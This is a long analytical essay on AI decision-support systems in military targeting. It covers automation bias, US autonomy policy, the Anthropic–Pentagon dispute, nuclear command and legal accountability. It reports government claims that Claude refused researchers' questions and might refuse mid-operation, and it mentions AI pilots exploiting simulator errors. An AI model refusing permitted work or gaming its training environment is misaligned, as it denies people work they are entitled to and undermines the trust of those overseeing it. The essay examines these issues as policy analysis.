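Whether a 20-second final look is reasonable or reckless depends on how much time analysts have already spent on the case, which could be a day or none at all. The system's logs could show which was more common, but the army has not published them.

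### Why the experiments and the reports differ

Time pressure alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. The cadets had 10 seconds or less to look at each aircraft and still mostly resisted wrong advice. Pressure can also make people slower to accept a machine's advice. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) cite a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders hesitated over AI recommendations and lost time questioning the system's logic. The outcome probably depends on whether there is enough time to check the advice. Ten seconds is enough to compare an aircraft's tail with a diagram, but not to find out why a man keeps changing his phone.

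None of these experiments tested the effect of a high volume of recommendations. The cadets did ten timed rounds and the Australian trainees watched 12 films, so nobody had to stay alert through hundreds of cases. Shereshevsky, whose own experiments found no automation bias, is more worried about the number of targets. He contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies used to leave many alone because they lacked the capacity to find or strike them. Without that limit, destruction could grow enormously even if every target were correctly identified. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would have shown more restraint without the software.

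Orders explain the behaviour reported in Gaza better than individual officers' bias does. The army had reportedly approved wide use of Lavender's lists, so an officer who accepted names quickly may have been doing what his superiors wanted. Participants in the experiments had no such encouragement. Kahn and colleagues similarly conclude that if an army's procedures call for more trust in software than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the procedures, and training individual officers to be sceptical won't correct it.

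Commanders also set the limit on expected civilian deaths. According to an NZ Herald article, Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli army, said that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The article also cites Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, which put the figure in the recent war at about 15 for a low-level militant. The army says that its assessments comply with the law of armed conflict. With a limit that high, an officer could fully understand a folder and still approve a strike that would have been out of the question in 2014. Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) argues that some such decisions may be reckless or intentional conduct, not mistakes. Better software or more careful reading would not prevent those decisions.

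Officers may develop a habit of accepting a system's recommendations over weeks of use, which a session of a few minutes can't reproduce. The advice in the cadets' experiment was wrong about half the time, so they had no run of good results to make them complacent. An officer whose system is right nine times in ten might see dozens of sound recommendations in a day. He might also never hear about the bad ones, because he seldom learns who was in the building that was struck.

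The participants also knew that researchers were watching them. Another reader of Schneier's blog reasonably wondered whether this had made the Israeli personnel more careful than they would be at work. An army could find out by adapting a test used in airport security, where software inserts fake pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that screeners inspect and records how many they miss. The army could add target folders that it knew to be wrong to the daily queue, count how many officers approved, and withdraw those before anyone could act on them. Officers would soon learn that some folders were fake, which might help by giving them a reason to keep looking.

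The volume of recommendations and the orders officers received together seem the most likely explanation for the approvals reported in Gaza, though the evidence for both comes largely from unnamed officers. The experiments therefore don't refute the reports, since officers can be wary of AI and still work in a process that gives them no time to question its recommendations and no official support for doing so.

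### What an explanation can do

Officers who distrust a system because they can't see its reasons may trust it more if it explains its recommendations. *Black Box Warfare* found that explanations reduced aversion to AI, and it says that participants evaluated recommendations more thoughtfully. But a rise in approval is an improvement only if it occurs mainly for the right recommendations.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Without explanations, officers approve 70 per cent of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. With explanations, they approve 90 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The staff now strike 180 more lawful targets and make ten more wrong strikes. Aversion has fallen and the list of approved targets is slightly more accurate, but more people have died by mistake. The commander has to judge whether the additional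 lawful strikes justify the additional wrong ones, and a single figure for overall trust hides that trade-off.

The kind of explanation probably matters a great deal. An officer can check an explanation such as "Tanker lorries seen on three dates; latest picture of the site taken seven years ago", and the age of the picture might be reason to stop the strike. She has nothing to check if the explanation is only "High confidence, consistent with enemy logistics". Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the designs that best reduced automation bias made people engage critically with the advice and verify it. The same research suggests that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

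Some explanations are also untrue. Hill and Blair warn that a system can produce a plausible account of its recommendation that has little to do with the calculation behind it. They compare this to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. A language model may do this when it writes a justification for a target that another program has already scored. Source data is safer because an officer can check whether a picture shows tanker lorries without knowing how the software used it, though she still won't know what the software left out.

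### Recommendations nobody can explain

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators thought was a mistake. The program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Later commentators credited it with winning the game. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects AI decision-support systems to show it when they recommend courses of action. An army that rejected every plan its officers couldn't understand would lose some of the best ones.

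The plan in front of Simpson's commander has obvious risks, but she can't see its benefits. If she rejects it and follows her own judgement, she can defend herself by the accepted standards of her profession, even if she loses. She therefore has a reason to be averse to the algorithm, whether or not it is better than she is.

Useful evidence would be the system's record in cases where it disagreed with commanders like her. In a hypothetical set of 100 past yes-or-no decisions, the system and the commanders were both right in 80 and both wrong in five. Only the system was right in ten, and only the commanders were right in the other five. The system's overall score is only five points higher, at 90 per cent against 85, but it was right twice as often in the 15 disagreements. A commander with no other information should therefore usually follow the system when they disagree.

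No such record exists for large military plans. A later version of AlphaGo played 4.9 million games against itself, under exact rules and with a clear winner each time. Wars are few, and people argue for decades about why one side won. Simulations can provide many more trials, but a program that practises in one may learn to exploit its errors, and a plan that relies on those errors looks just as strange as a brilliant one. Simpson describes simulated dogfights that an AI pilot won 5–0, partly by flying straight at its opponent and firing head-on, which pilots are not allowed to do in training because it is so dangerous. He leaves open how well the AI would do in a real aircraft.

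A commander can check much of what could go wrong with an AI system's plan without understanding why the plan is clever. She can confirm that the aircraft have enough fuel and that every target has passed validation, and ask what happens to the troops and nearby civilians if the plan fails. If the answers are acceptable and the system has done well in realistic trials, following the plan seems defensible. The decision is easier to defend when she can reverse it, as when she sends supplies down an unexpected road and can recall them if the road is blocked.

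An unexplained recommendation about what to attack is different, because whether the tanks at the edge of the town hold fuel is a question of fact, and a score without reasons gives the officer nothing to compare with other evidence. Defenders of such scores could seriously argue that a 99 per cent record is itself good evidence, perhaps better than a tired analyst's opinion, if the record came from the same kind of target in the same war and nobody had time to look further. But there is nearly always time to get a recent picture before a planned strike, and a system's average record doesn't show what is unusual about this site.

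Hill and Blair think that commanders will need to trust some plans they can't understand. They cite General Sherman, who thought General Grant's plan for the 1863 Vicksburg campaign was reckless but followed it because he knew and trusted Grant. The example makes bold plans look a little better than they are, because the campaign is famous for having worked. To build trust without explanations, Hill and Blair propose running several independently developed AI systems on the same problem, much as artillery crews calculate firing data twice and fire only if the results match. Recommendations the systems agreed on would go forward, and disagreements would go to a person.

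Comparing the answers of several systems could catch many ordinary errors. If three systems are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in only one case in 1,000. But the comparison would help little with a military version of AlphaGo's move. If only one system finds the brilliant plan, the others will disagree with it, and the plan will go to an officer who can't tell whether it is brilliant or wrong. Agreement is also weak evidence when the systems share a source. Three programs that took their label for the school at Minab from the military's main target database would all have identified it as a naval facility.

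## Rules on human approval of strikes

American law makes commanders responsible for the strikes they authorise. It places no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the kill chain, according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians, whatever technology they use. It sets no minimum time for checking a target, but a court might still find that an officer who approved a target after 20 seconds could feasibly have done more.

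### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main written policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats have explained in United Nations talks that the word is deliberately flexible and that judgement over the use of force does not have to mean manual control of the weapon. On this reading, a captain who switches her ship's air defences to automatic as missiles approach has exercised judgement, even though nobody approves each shot.

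The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human operator to be in the loop, though a Pentagon official told Lyngaas that, under the directive, one "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive sets out how the department can approve weapons that need no operator's intervention once activated. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before formal development and again before forces field them. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

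A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. It needs testing and a legal review but is exempt from the senior review. The definition includes weapons that identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them, as long as the operator selects the targets.

AI decision-support systems such as Maven often do those three things too, but on a headquarters computer. The directive covers only weapon systems, and software that recommends a fuel depot as a target to an officer, who then sends an aircraft, is probably not a weapon system. A lawyer could argue that Maven becomes part of one when it passes approved fire orders directly to artillery. Even if that argument succeeded, the combination would count as semi-autonomous because a person still selects the target, so the senior review would not apply. The definitions are also in dispute, and *The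 Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) identifies the lack of an agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

Less strict guidance does cover decision-support software. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system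 after deployment.

Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had permission in 2023 to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction.

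### The April 2026 doctrine and the overdue update

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a future shift from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or a human on the loop. According to the chapter, faster warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The passages that Bloomberg quotes do not specify which actions the AI would initiate. The description could cover software that redirects a drone's camera while an analyst watches, or software that starts an attack, which is much more worrying.

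The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, describes automation as no replacement for human thinking, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply any. It expects AI to help corroborate target data by comparing several sources. That would help only if the sources were independent, and the databases behind the Belgrade embassy bombing were not.

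When asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not strictly contradict the chapter, because the official described current practice and the chapter is about the future. But the official did not define a critical decision or promise that the arrangement would last.

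President Trump then ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. He gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. It may have finished one without announcing it, although a 2023 law requires it to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never be made public.

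The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what the update should contain. The White House wants AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum's section on accountability holds commanders accountable for meeting obligations on free speech, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties, but does not mention strike authorisation. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. If the new directive adopts it for strikes, a person could meet the standard even if they noticed a mistake only after the strike.

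Some pressure for a new directive came from the pace of spending. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports on a May 2026 Senate hearing about a request to raise the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that it "absolutely needs updating", though mainly because of the threat from adversaries and lessons from Iran. He expected the policy to change more often in future.

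### Anthropic and the Pentagon

With the official rules so open, one supplier tried to set limits by contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", but the company objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. When negotiations broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which allows the department to keep Anthropic's products out of defence contracts. The designation became formal on 3 March 2026, four days after he announced it.

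In court, the Pentagon questioned whether it could rely on Claude during operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports the government's evidence that, at one agency, Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions and Anthropic had claimed that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Anthropic denied that it was a risk and argued that the designation required a finding of malice, which Hegseth had not made. It also accused the government of punishing it for speaking publicly about AI policy.

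Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and courts upheld only one of the designations. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the designation made under a law about the risk that an adversary will compromise a system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this second law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system, so the majority did not require hostile intent, although the dissenting judge thought the law required it.

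The majority found that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access the model after delivery. It excused the department for not following the required procedure before the designation, finding the failure harmless. In a brief supporting Anthropic, seventeen former security officials called the process a sham because the reasons had come after the decision.

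Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation upheld in Washington stays in force, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), and the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work.

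A contractual limit is less dangerous than a sudden refusal, because a commander who knows about the limit before the war can plan around it and buy a different model for the excluded task. But the claim about the potential operation suggests that the two sides could still disagree, shortly before an operation, about what a limit covers. The Pentagon can also argue that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its forces fight. That argument concerns who sets the limit and doesn't settle whether forces should let machines make the final decision.

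The June memorandum adopts the Pentagon's position for future contracts. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable AI systems that American forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

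Anthropic's two limits would have done little to prevent hasty approvals, even if the Pentagon had accepted both. Claude could still have helped prepare thousands of targets for officers to approve, because a system in which a person approves each strike is not a fully autonomous weapon.

### Congress

Congress could write a rule on human approval into the annual defence authorisation act. The Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and career fields, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That provision, which existed only in the Senate version, does not specify how a person must approve a strike. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to add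 safeguards to the final act.

### Nuclear decisions

American nuclear policy is stricter. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the requirement to some of the work of advisers and warning systems, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. The Biden administration repeated the rule in a 2024 framework for AI in national security. Trump's memorandum rescinds the 2024 presidential memorandum that ordered the framework, along with "associated guidance", which probably includes the framework itself. Congress's statement of policy in the defence act for fiscal 2025 remains. Under it, AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

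In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) find that the major nuclear powers seem to agree that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but have not ruled out AI in the systems that warn of an attack. Supporters hope that faster detection would give leaders more time, since a missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch. Amoroso and colleagues reply that somebody would have to verify the alarm, which could use up the time saved. If AI raised the alarm four minutes sooner but its output took six minutes longer to verify than a radar operator's report, the president would have two minutes less to decide.

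Skipping verification would be reckless even with very accurate software. Suppose a system checked every hour for an attack and raised a false alarm in one check out of 100,000. At 8,760 checks a year, that is one false alarm about every 11 years. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every alarm to date would have been false. A leader who retaliated in good faith would have started a nuclear war by mistake, and international lawyers have not settled whether such a mistake can excuse the use of force.

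### Britain, China and the treaty talks

Britain has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. It supports "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout the life of weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American wording, this allows the human involvement to take place in design and testing, and doesn't guarantee that anyone examines a particular target. Britain is bound by Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified. The protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. That duty applies whichever software proposed the target, so it covers decision support better than any rule about autonomous weapons does. Britain has also promised to keep human control of its nuclear weapons.

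China told United Nations talks in 2022 that states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It listed five features of such weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can learn to exceed human expectations. The ban would presumably not cover a weapon with a working off switch. In a separate 2024 statement by Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, China and the United States agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment without inspections.

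UN Secretary-General António Guterres and many governments want a treaty banning weapons that kill without human control. Most proposals would not cover AI decision-support systems, because a person formally makes the decision. Amoroso and colleagues therefore want states to regulate these systems too, in a treaty if possible and otherwise in national doctrine and military manuals. They recommend designing the software around the people who use it, dividing responsibility clearly within the command, and training staff to resist automation bias.

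### An officer with an approval button

Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. It has no agreed legal definition. In most versions, a person has meaningful control of a strike if she understands what the weapon will do and what it will hit, has time to judge the attack, can stop it and can be held responsible for it. A person who only confirms what the machine proposes does not have meaningful control.

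An officer can count as a human in the loop even when she has little chance to exercise judgement. For example, she might have 30 seconds to approve or reject a strike on a fuel depot that the software has scored at 0.94, with nothing to consult except the file that produced the score and a superior who tracks how many targets she approves. The software's designers can also say that they allowed for human judgement, because she is formally free to press "reject".

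Her control would be meaningful if her answer depended on whether the depot was a lawful target. Let $r$ be the share of correct recommendations that she approves and $a$, as before, the share of wrong ones. The difference between them is a rough measure of what her judgement adds:

$$d = r - a$$

An officer who approves 98 per cent of both correct and wrong recommendations has a $d$ of zero. So does one who rejects a fifth of targets at random, although her record would look much more independent. An officer who approves 90 per cent of the correct recommendations and 20 per cent of the wrong ones has a $d$ of 0.7. The measure works for mistaken identity but not for proportionality, because nobody has a set of correct answers on proportionality to compare her decisions with.

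Simply having more time wouldn't much help the person approving the depot strike. The CIA discussed the Belgrade target at three meetings, and the reviewers still lacked a reliable location. If she spent an hour rereading the same file, she would probably approve the strike with more confidence. Independent information, such as last week's picture of the site, would help more if she had time to look at it.

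Even with both, she may not feel free to refuse. Amoroso and colleagues cite an Israeli source who said that members of the targeting division felt judged by how many targets they generated. They also point out that an officer who wrongly overrides the system will bear the blame personally, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. Her freedom to refuse therefore depends on how her superiors treat a refusal that loses them a real target.

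The same problem came up in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing in Congress on 16 September. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. The commission can publicise such a warning but cannot pass laws. The warning is sound for the officer who gives the final approval, but it does not follow that she needs to review every strike at length. Analysts may have examined the depot for a week before she saw it. In that case, the meaningful control lies with them and with the commander who set their standards, and she needs a reliable way to know that they did the work.

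The approving officer may also be short of time because of her commanders' choices. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between time that is inherently short, as in a nuclear alert, and time that commanders make short by demanding more targets. General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command until 2025, said at Vanderbilt University that his command had built a system able to strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. Checking each of 1,000 targets independently for half an hour would take about 63 officers a day, each working an eight-hour shift. That is a real demand on staff, but a small one for a campaign of that size.

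### The cost of waiting

Commanders reply that slow approval also kills people. Michael told the Senate that a space-based interceptor might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys, which is too little time for a committee to meet. In a September 2026 memo, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The memo concerns approvals to supply forces with defences against drones and does not change the rules for using them, but the reasoning also applies to strikes.

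How strong the reply is depends on the target. Let $p$ be the chance that the target is correct, $w$ the chance that it does its harm before a check is finished, and $L$ the number of people it would then kill. Let $c$ be the chance that the check would catch a mistake, and $K$ the number of civilians a mistaken strike would kill. Counting only expected deaths, waiting costs more than it saves when

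$$p \, w \, L > (1 - p) \, c \, K$$

For a suspected missile launcher with $p = 0.9$, $w = 0.8$, $L = 10$, $c = 0.8$ and $K = 10$, waiting causes 7.2 expected deaths and prevents 0.8, so the commander has a strong reason to strike at once. For the fuel depot, $w$ is only 0.01 if the batteries have fuel in reserve. With the other values unchanged, waiting then causes 0.09 expected deaths and still prevents 0.8. A single rule on speed would therefore not suit both targets. The law does not let a commander decide by this calculation alone, because she must also judge proportionality and give a person the benefit of the doubt.

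The school at Minab was much more like the depot than the launcher. The building was not going to move, and a wall had separated it from the base for about ten years. Commanders have a good reason not to stop for checks on the first morning of a war, since hitting many sites at once protects pilots and keeps the enemy from recovering, and pausing over every file would lose the surprise. But that does less to justify not having done the checks in the months before, when nobody was under fire and the target was already on file.

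## Who answers for a wrong strike

After a strike on the wrong building, the state may owe compensation, a court may convict somebody, the armed forces may punish their own members, and legislators or voters may hold the people in charge responsible. These outcomes depend on different facts, so a strike can lead to one without the others.

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do. Claimants have to show that those forces broke a rule, but they do not have to identify the officer at fault, so it matters little whether an analyst or a program proposed the target. States often pay without admitting a breach. The United States paid China $28 million for bombing its embassy in Belgrade, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

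Criminal liability falls on individuals. States must investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed and prosecute where appropriate, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross factsheet *Penal Repression of Serious Violations of International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The International Criminal Court can take a case only if the state is unwilling or genuinely unable to pursue it. The United States has not joined the court, so an American officer would most likely face an American court-martial.

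Military discipline also covers lesser faults, such as carelessness. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, Central Command disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command. Its inquiry found breaches of the law of armed conflict but no war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others for the Belgrade bombing. The Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 strike in Kabul.

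Political accountability doesn't require a breach of the law. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* describes two hearings in May 2026 with Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command. A senator asked whether his command had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran, and he said it had not. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend reviewing those reports, and that only the school at Minab matched an American strike. The questions clearly had an effect, though a weekend is a short time to assess nearly 40 reports.

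### When a commander answers for her subordinates

A commander who orders a war crime is directly guilty of it. Command responsibility is a separate rule for a commander who lets her subordinates commit one. The ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* sets out its elements:

- She had effective control over the people who committed the crime, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish it. Formal rank doesn't settle this, and political leaders can have such control too.
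- She knew, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit the crime or had committed it.
- She failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent or punish it.

Command responsibility is not strict liability, so a commander who did everything she reasonably could is not guilty just because her subordinates committed a crime. But judges held, in a ruling that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, that a commander who ignores a warning can't make up for it by punishing the culprits later. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, sets a stricter standard for military commanders than for civilian superiors. A commander is liable if she should have known about the crimes, but a civilian superior is liable only if he knew or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

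All these elements refer to a subordinate's crime. If there was none, the commander had nothing to prevent or punish. Meloni (2007) examines a long dispute over whether the commander shares the guilt for that crime or commits a separate offence by neglecting her duty. Even on the second view, she is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime.

Under the Rome Statute, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker intends to attack civilians. An officer who acts on a false positive, honestly believing that a civilian site is military, lacks that intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Carelessness alone does not meet either standard.

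### The same mistake by an analyst and by software

In a hypothetical case, an analyst nominates storage tanks at the edge of a town as a target, identifying them as a fuel depot. A lawyer clears the target folder and a commander approves the strike. The tanks hold drinking water, and the strike kills nine people queueing there.

If all three officers believed on reasonable grounds that the tanks held fuel, none of them committed a war crime, and command responsibility doesn't arise. If its forces took all feasible precautions, the state may not have broken the law either, but it could still pay the families.

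The result is different if the analyst had read a report of families collecting water at the tanks and left it out of the folder because her section was short of targets. She knowingly risked killing civilians, and a court that treats recklessness as sufficient for guilt could convict her. The lawyer never saw the report. He has no power over the analyst, so command responsibility doesn't apply to him, but his superiors could discipline him if he failed to ask an obvious question.

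The commander isn't directly guilty, because she believed the folder. But she controls the analyst, so if other staff had warned her that this analyst was hiding evidence of civilians, she arguably had reason to know what would happen, and doing nothing would make her liable. If she learns of the concealment only after the strike, she has to have the analyst investigated, and she becomes liable if she covers it up.

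In the software version of the case, a program nominates the tanks with a score of 0.94, and the analyst accepts the nomination after 20 seconds. The report about the families is on a network that the program can't access. Nobody hid the report, so this version lacks the one guilty decision in the human version. The program has no intentions and can't commit a crime, so the commander can't be liable for failing to prevent one by it. The analyst was hasty, but a prosecutor would have to prove that she knew unchecked nominations were often wrong and accepted the risk. That would be hard if her superiors had approved accepting nominations this quickly.

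The commander, on the other hand, may be in a worse position than before. Armies rarely measure an analyst's error rate, but they can test software. Suppose a test report showed her that one nomination in ten was wrong, and she knew that her staff spent 20 seconds on each. Although she couldn't have known that these tanks were one of the mistakes, she would have known that her headquarters was approving strikes without checks it could have made. That counts against her as the person who approved this strike, whatever her subordinates did, and would be ample reason to relieve her of command.

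The lawyer can also make a new mistake by taking a score of 0.94, which is not a legal finding, as proof that the tanks are a military objective. He would then have skipped the question he was there to answer. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* argues that such outputs are likely to influence how officers classify people under the law, even when the software doesn't assign a legal status. An inquiry would also have to look outside the headquarters, at whoever chose the threshold and whoever decided that the software could do without the other network.

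### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for harm done by learning machines that their makers and users can't fully predict. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, point out that much of the later debate has also been about such weapons, with comparatively little attention to decision support. Applied to a target nomination, the argument runs like this:

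1. Somebody should bear responsibility when a strike wrongly kills civilians.
2. People are responsible only for what they could control and foresee.
3. Nobody could control or foresee the particular mistake that a learning system made.
4. The system can't be responsible, because it can't understand blame or suffer punishment.
5. So nobody is responsible, although somebody should be.

The third premise is the weakest for AI decision-support systems, because a person still had to approve the strike. The commander couldn't have predicted the software's mistake about the water tanks, but she could have asked for a recent picture. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the Joint Chiefs, said investigators of the Minab strike would ask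 whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. They can answer that without knowing why the software erred.

Holding the approving officer responsible can be unfair. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. An officer is in that position if she has 30 seconds and one file to review a strike, and a superior who counts her approvals. Punishing her might satisfy the public without holding the people who designed her job responsible.

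Some of those people could foresee a lot. In the earlier example of a region with a million inhabitants, choosing the lower threshold put 6,790 more civilians on the list. Whoever chose it couldn't have named any of them, but could have estimated the number. Müller and colleagues also include integrators, who fit an AI system into an existing organisation and train its users. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators. In the invented case, an integrator might have failed to connect the network that held the report about the families.

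Criminal law is poorly suited to officials who set the thresholds for AI targeting systems. Every artillery commander knows that some shells will go astray, and that knowledge doesn't make her a war criminal. Discipline and political accountability work better, because a minister can dismiss an official for choosing a reckless threshold without proving that the official meant to kill anyone.

Defenders of AI decision support can also argue that the state remains responsible even if no individual is. That may be enough to get victims' families compensated. State responsibility does less to prevent the next mistake, since the money comes from taxpayers and the same officials may carry on as before. Victims often have no court where they can make a foreign state pay.

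Strict liability would close the gap by dropping the second premise, so someone would answer for the deaths regardless of fault. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, reject it and argue for another approach. Imprisoning an officer who took every reasonable care would be unjust, and would give the next officer little reason to behave differently. Strict liability for compensation is easier to defend, because a government or vendor can price the risk in advance.

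Armies have also had this problem for longer than the argument implies. No court convicted anyone for the attacks in Kunduz and Kabul, and nobody has blamed AI for either. With AI, it seems that inquiries more often find no single bad decision, only several people who each relied on someone or something else.

### An official and a program

An official who recommended the strike can testify about her reasons. An opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft argues that an algorithm can't be cross-examined, while the law assumes that whoever attacks can state the facts that made the target lawful. This is a fair criticism of a score given without reasons, but people are unreliable witnesses too. Crew members of the *Vincennes* described a descending aircraft, but the Aegis recordings showed that it was climbing. If investigators have a stored copy of the software, they can change one detail of its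 input at a time to see what moved the score. They can't do that with an analyst, though she can tell them what she suspected but never wrote down, and who put pressure on her.

Officials can also resign. Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state, opposed the April 1980 mission to rescue American hostages from Tehran. He told President Carter beforehand that he would resign whatever the outcome, and he did. His resignation let the public know that a senior member of the government had thought the plan wrong. If a program gives a plan a low score, the president can ignore the score without political consequences, and the public may never hear about it.

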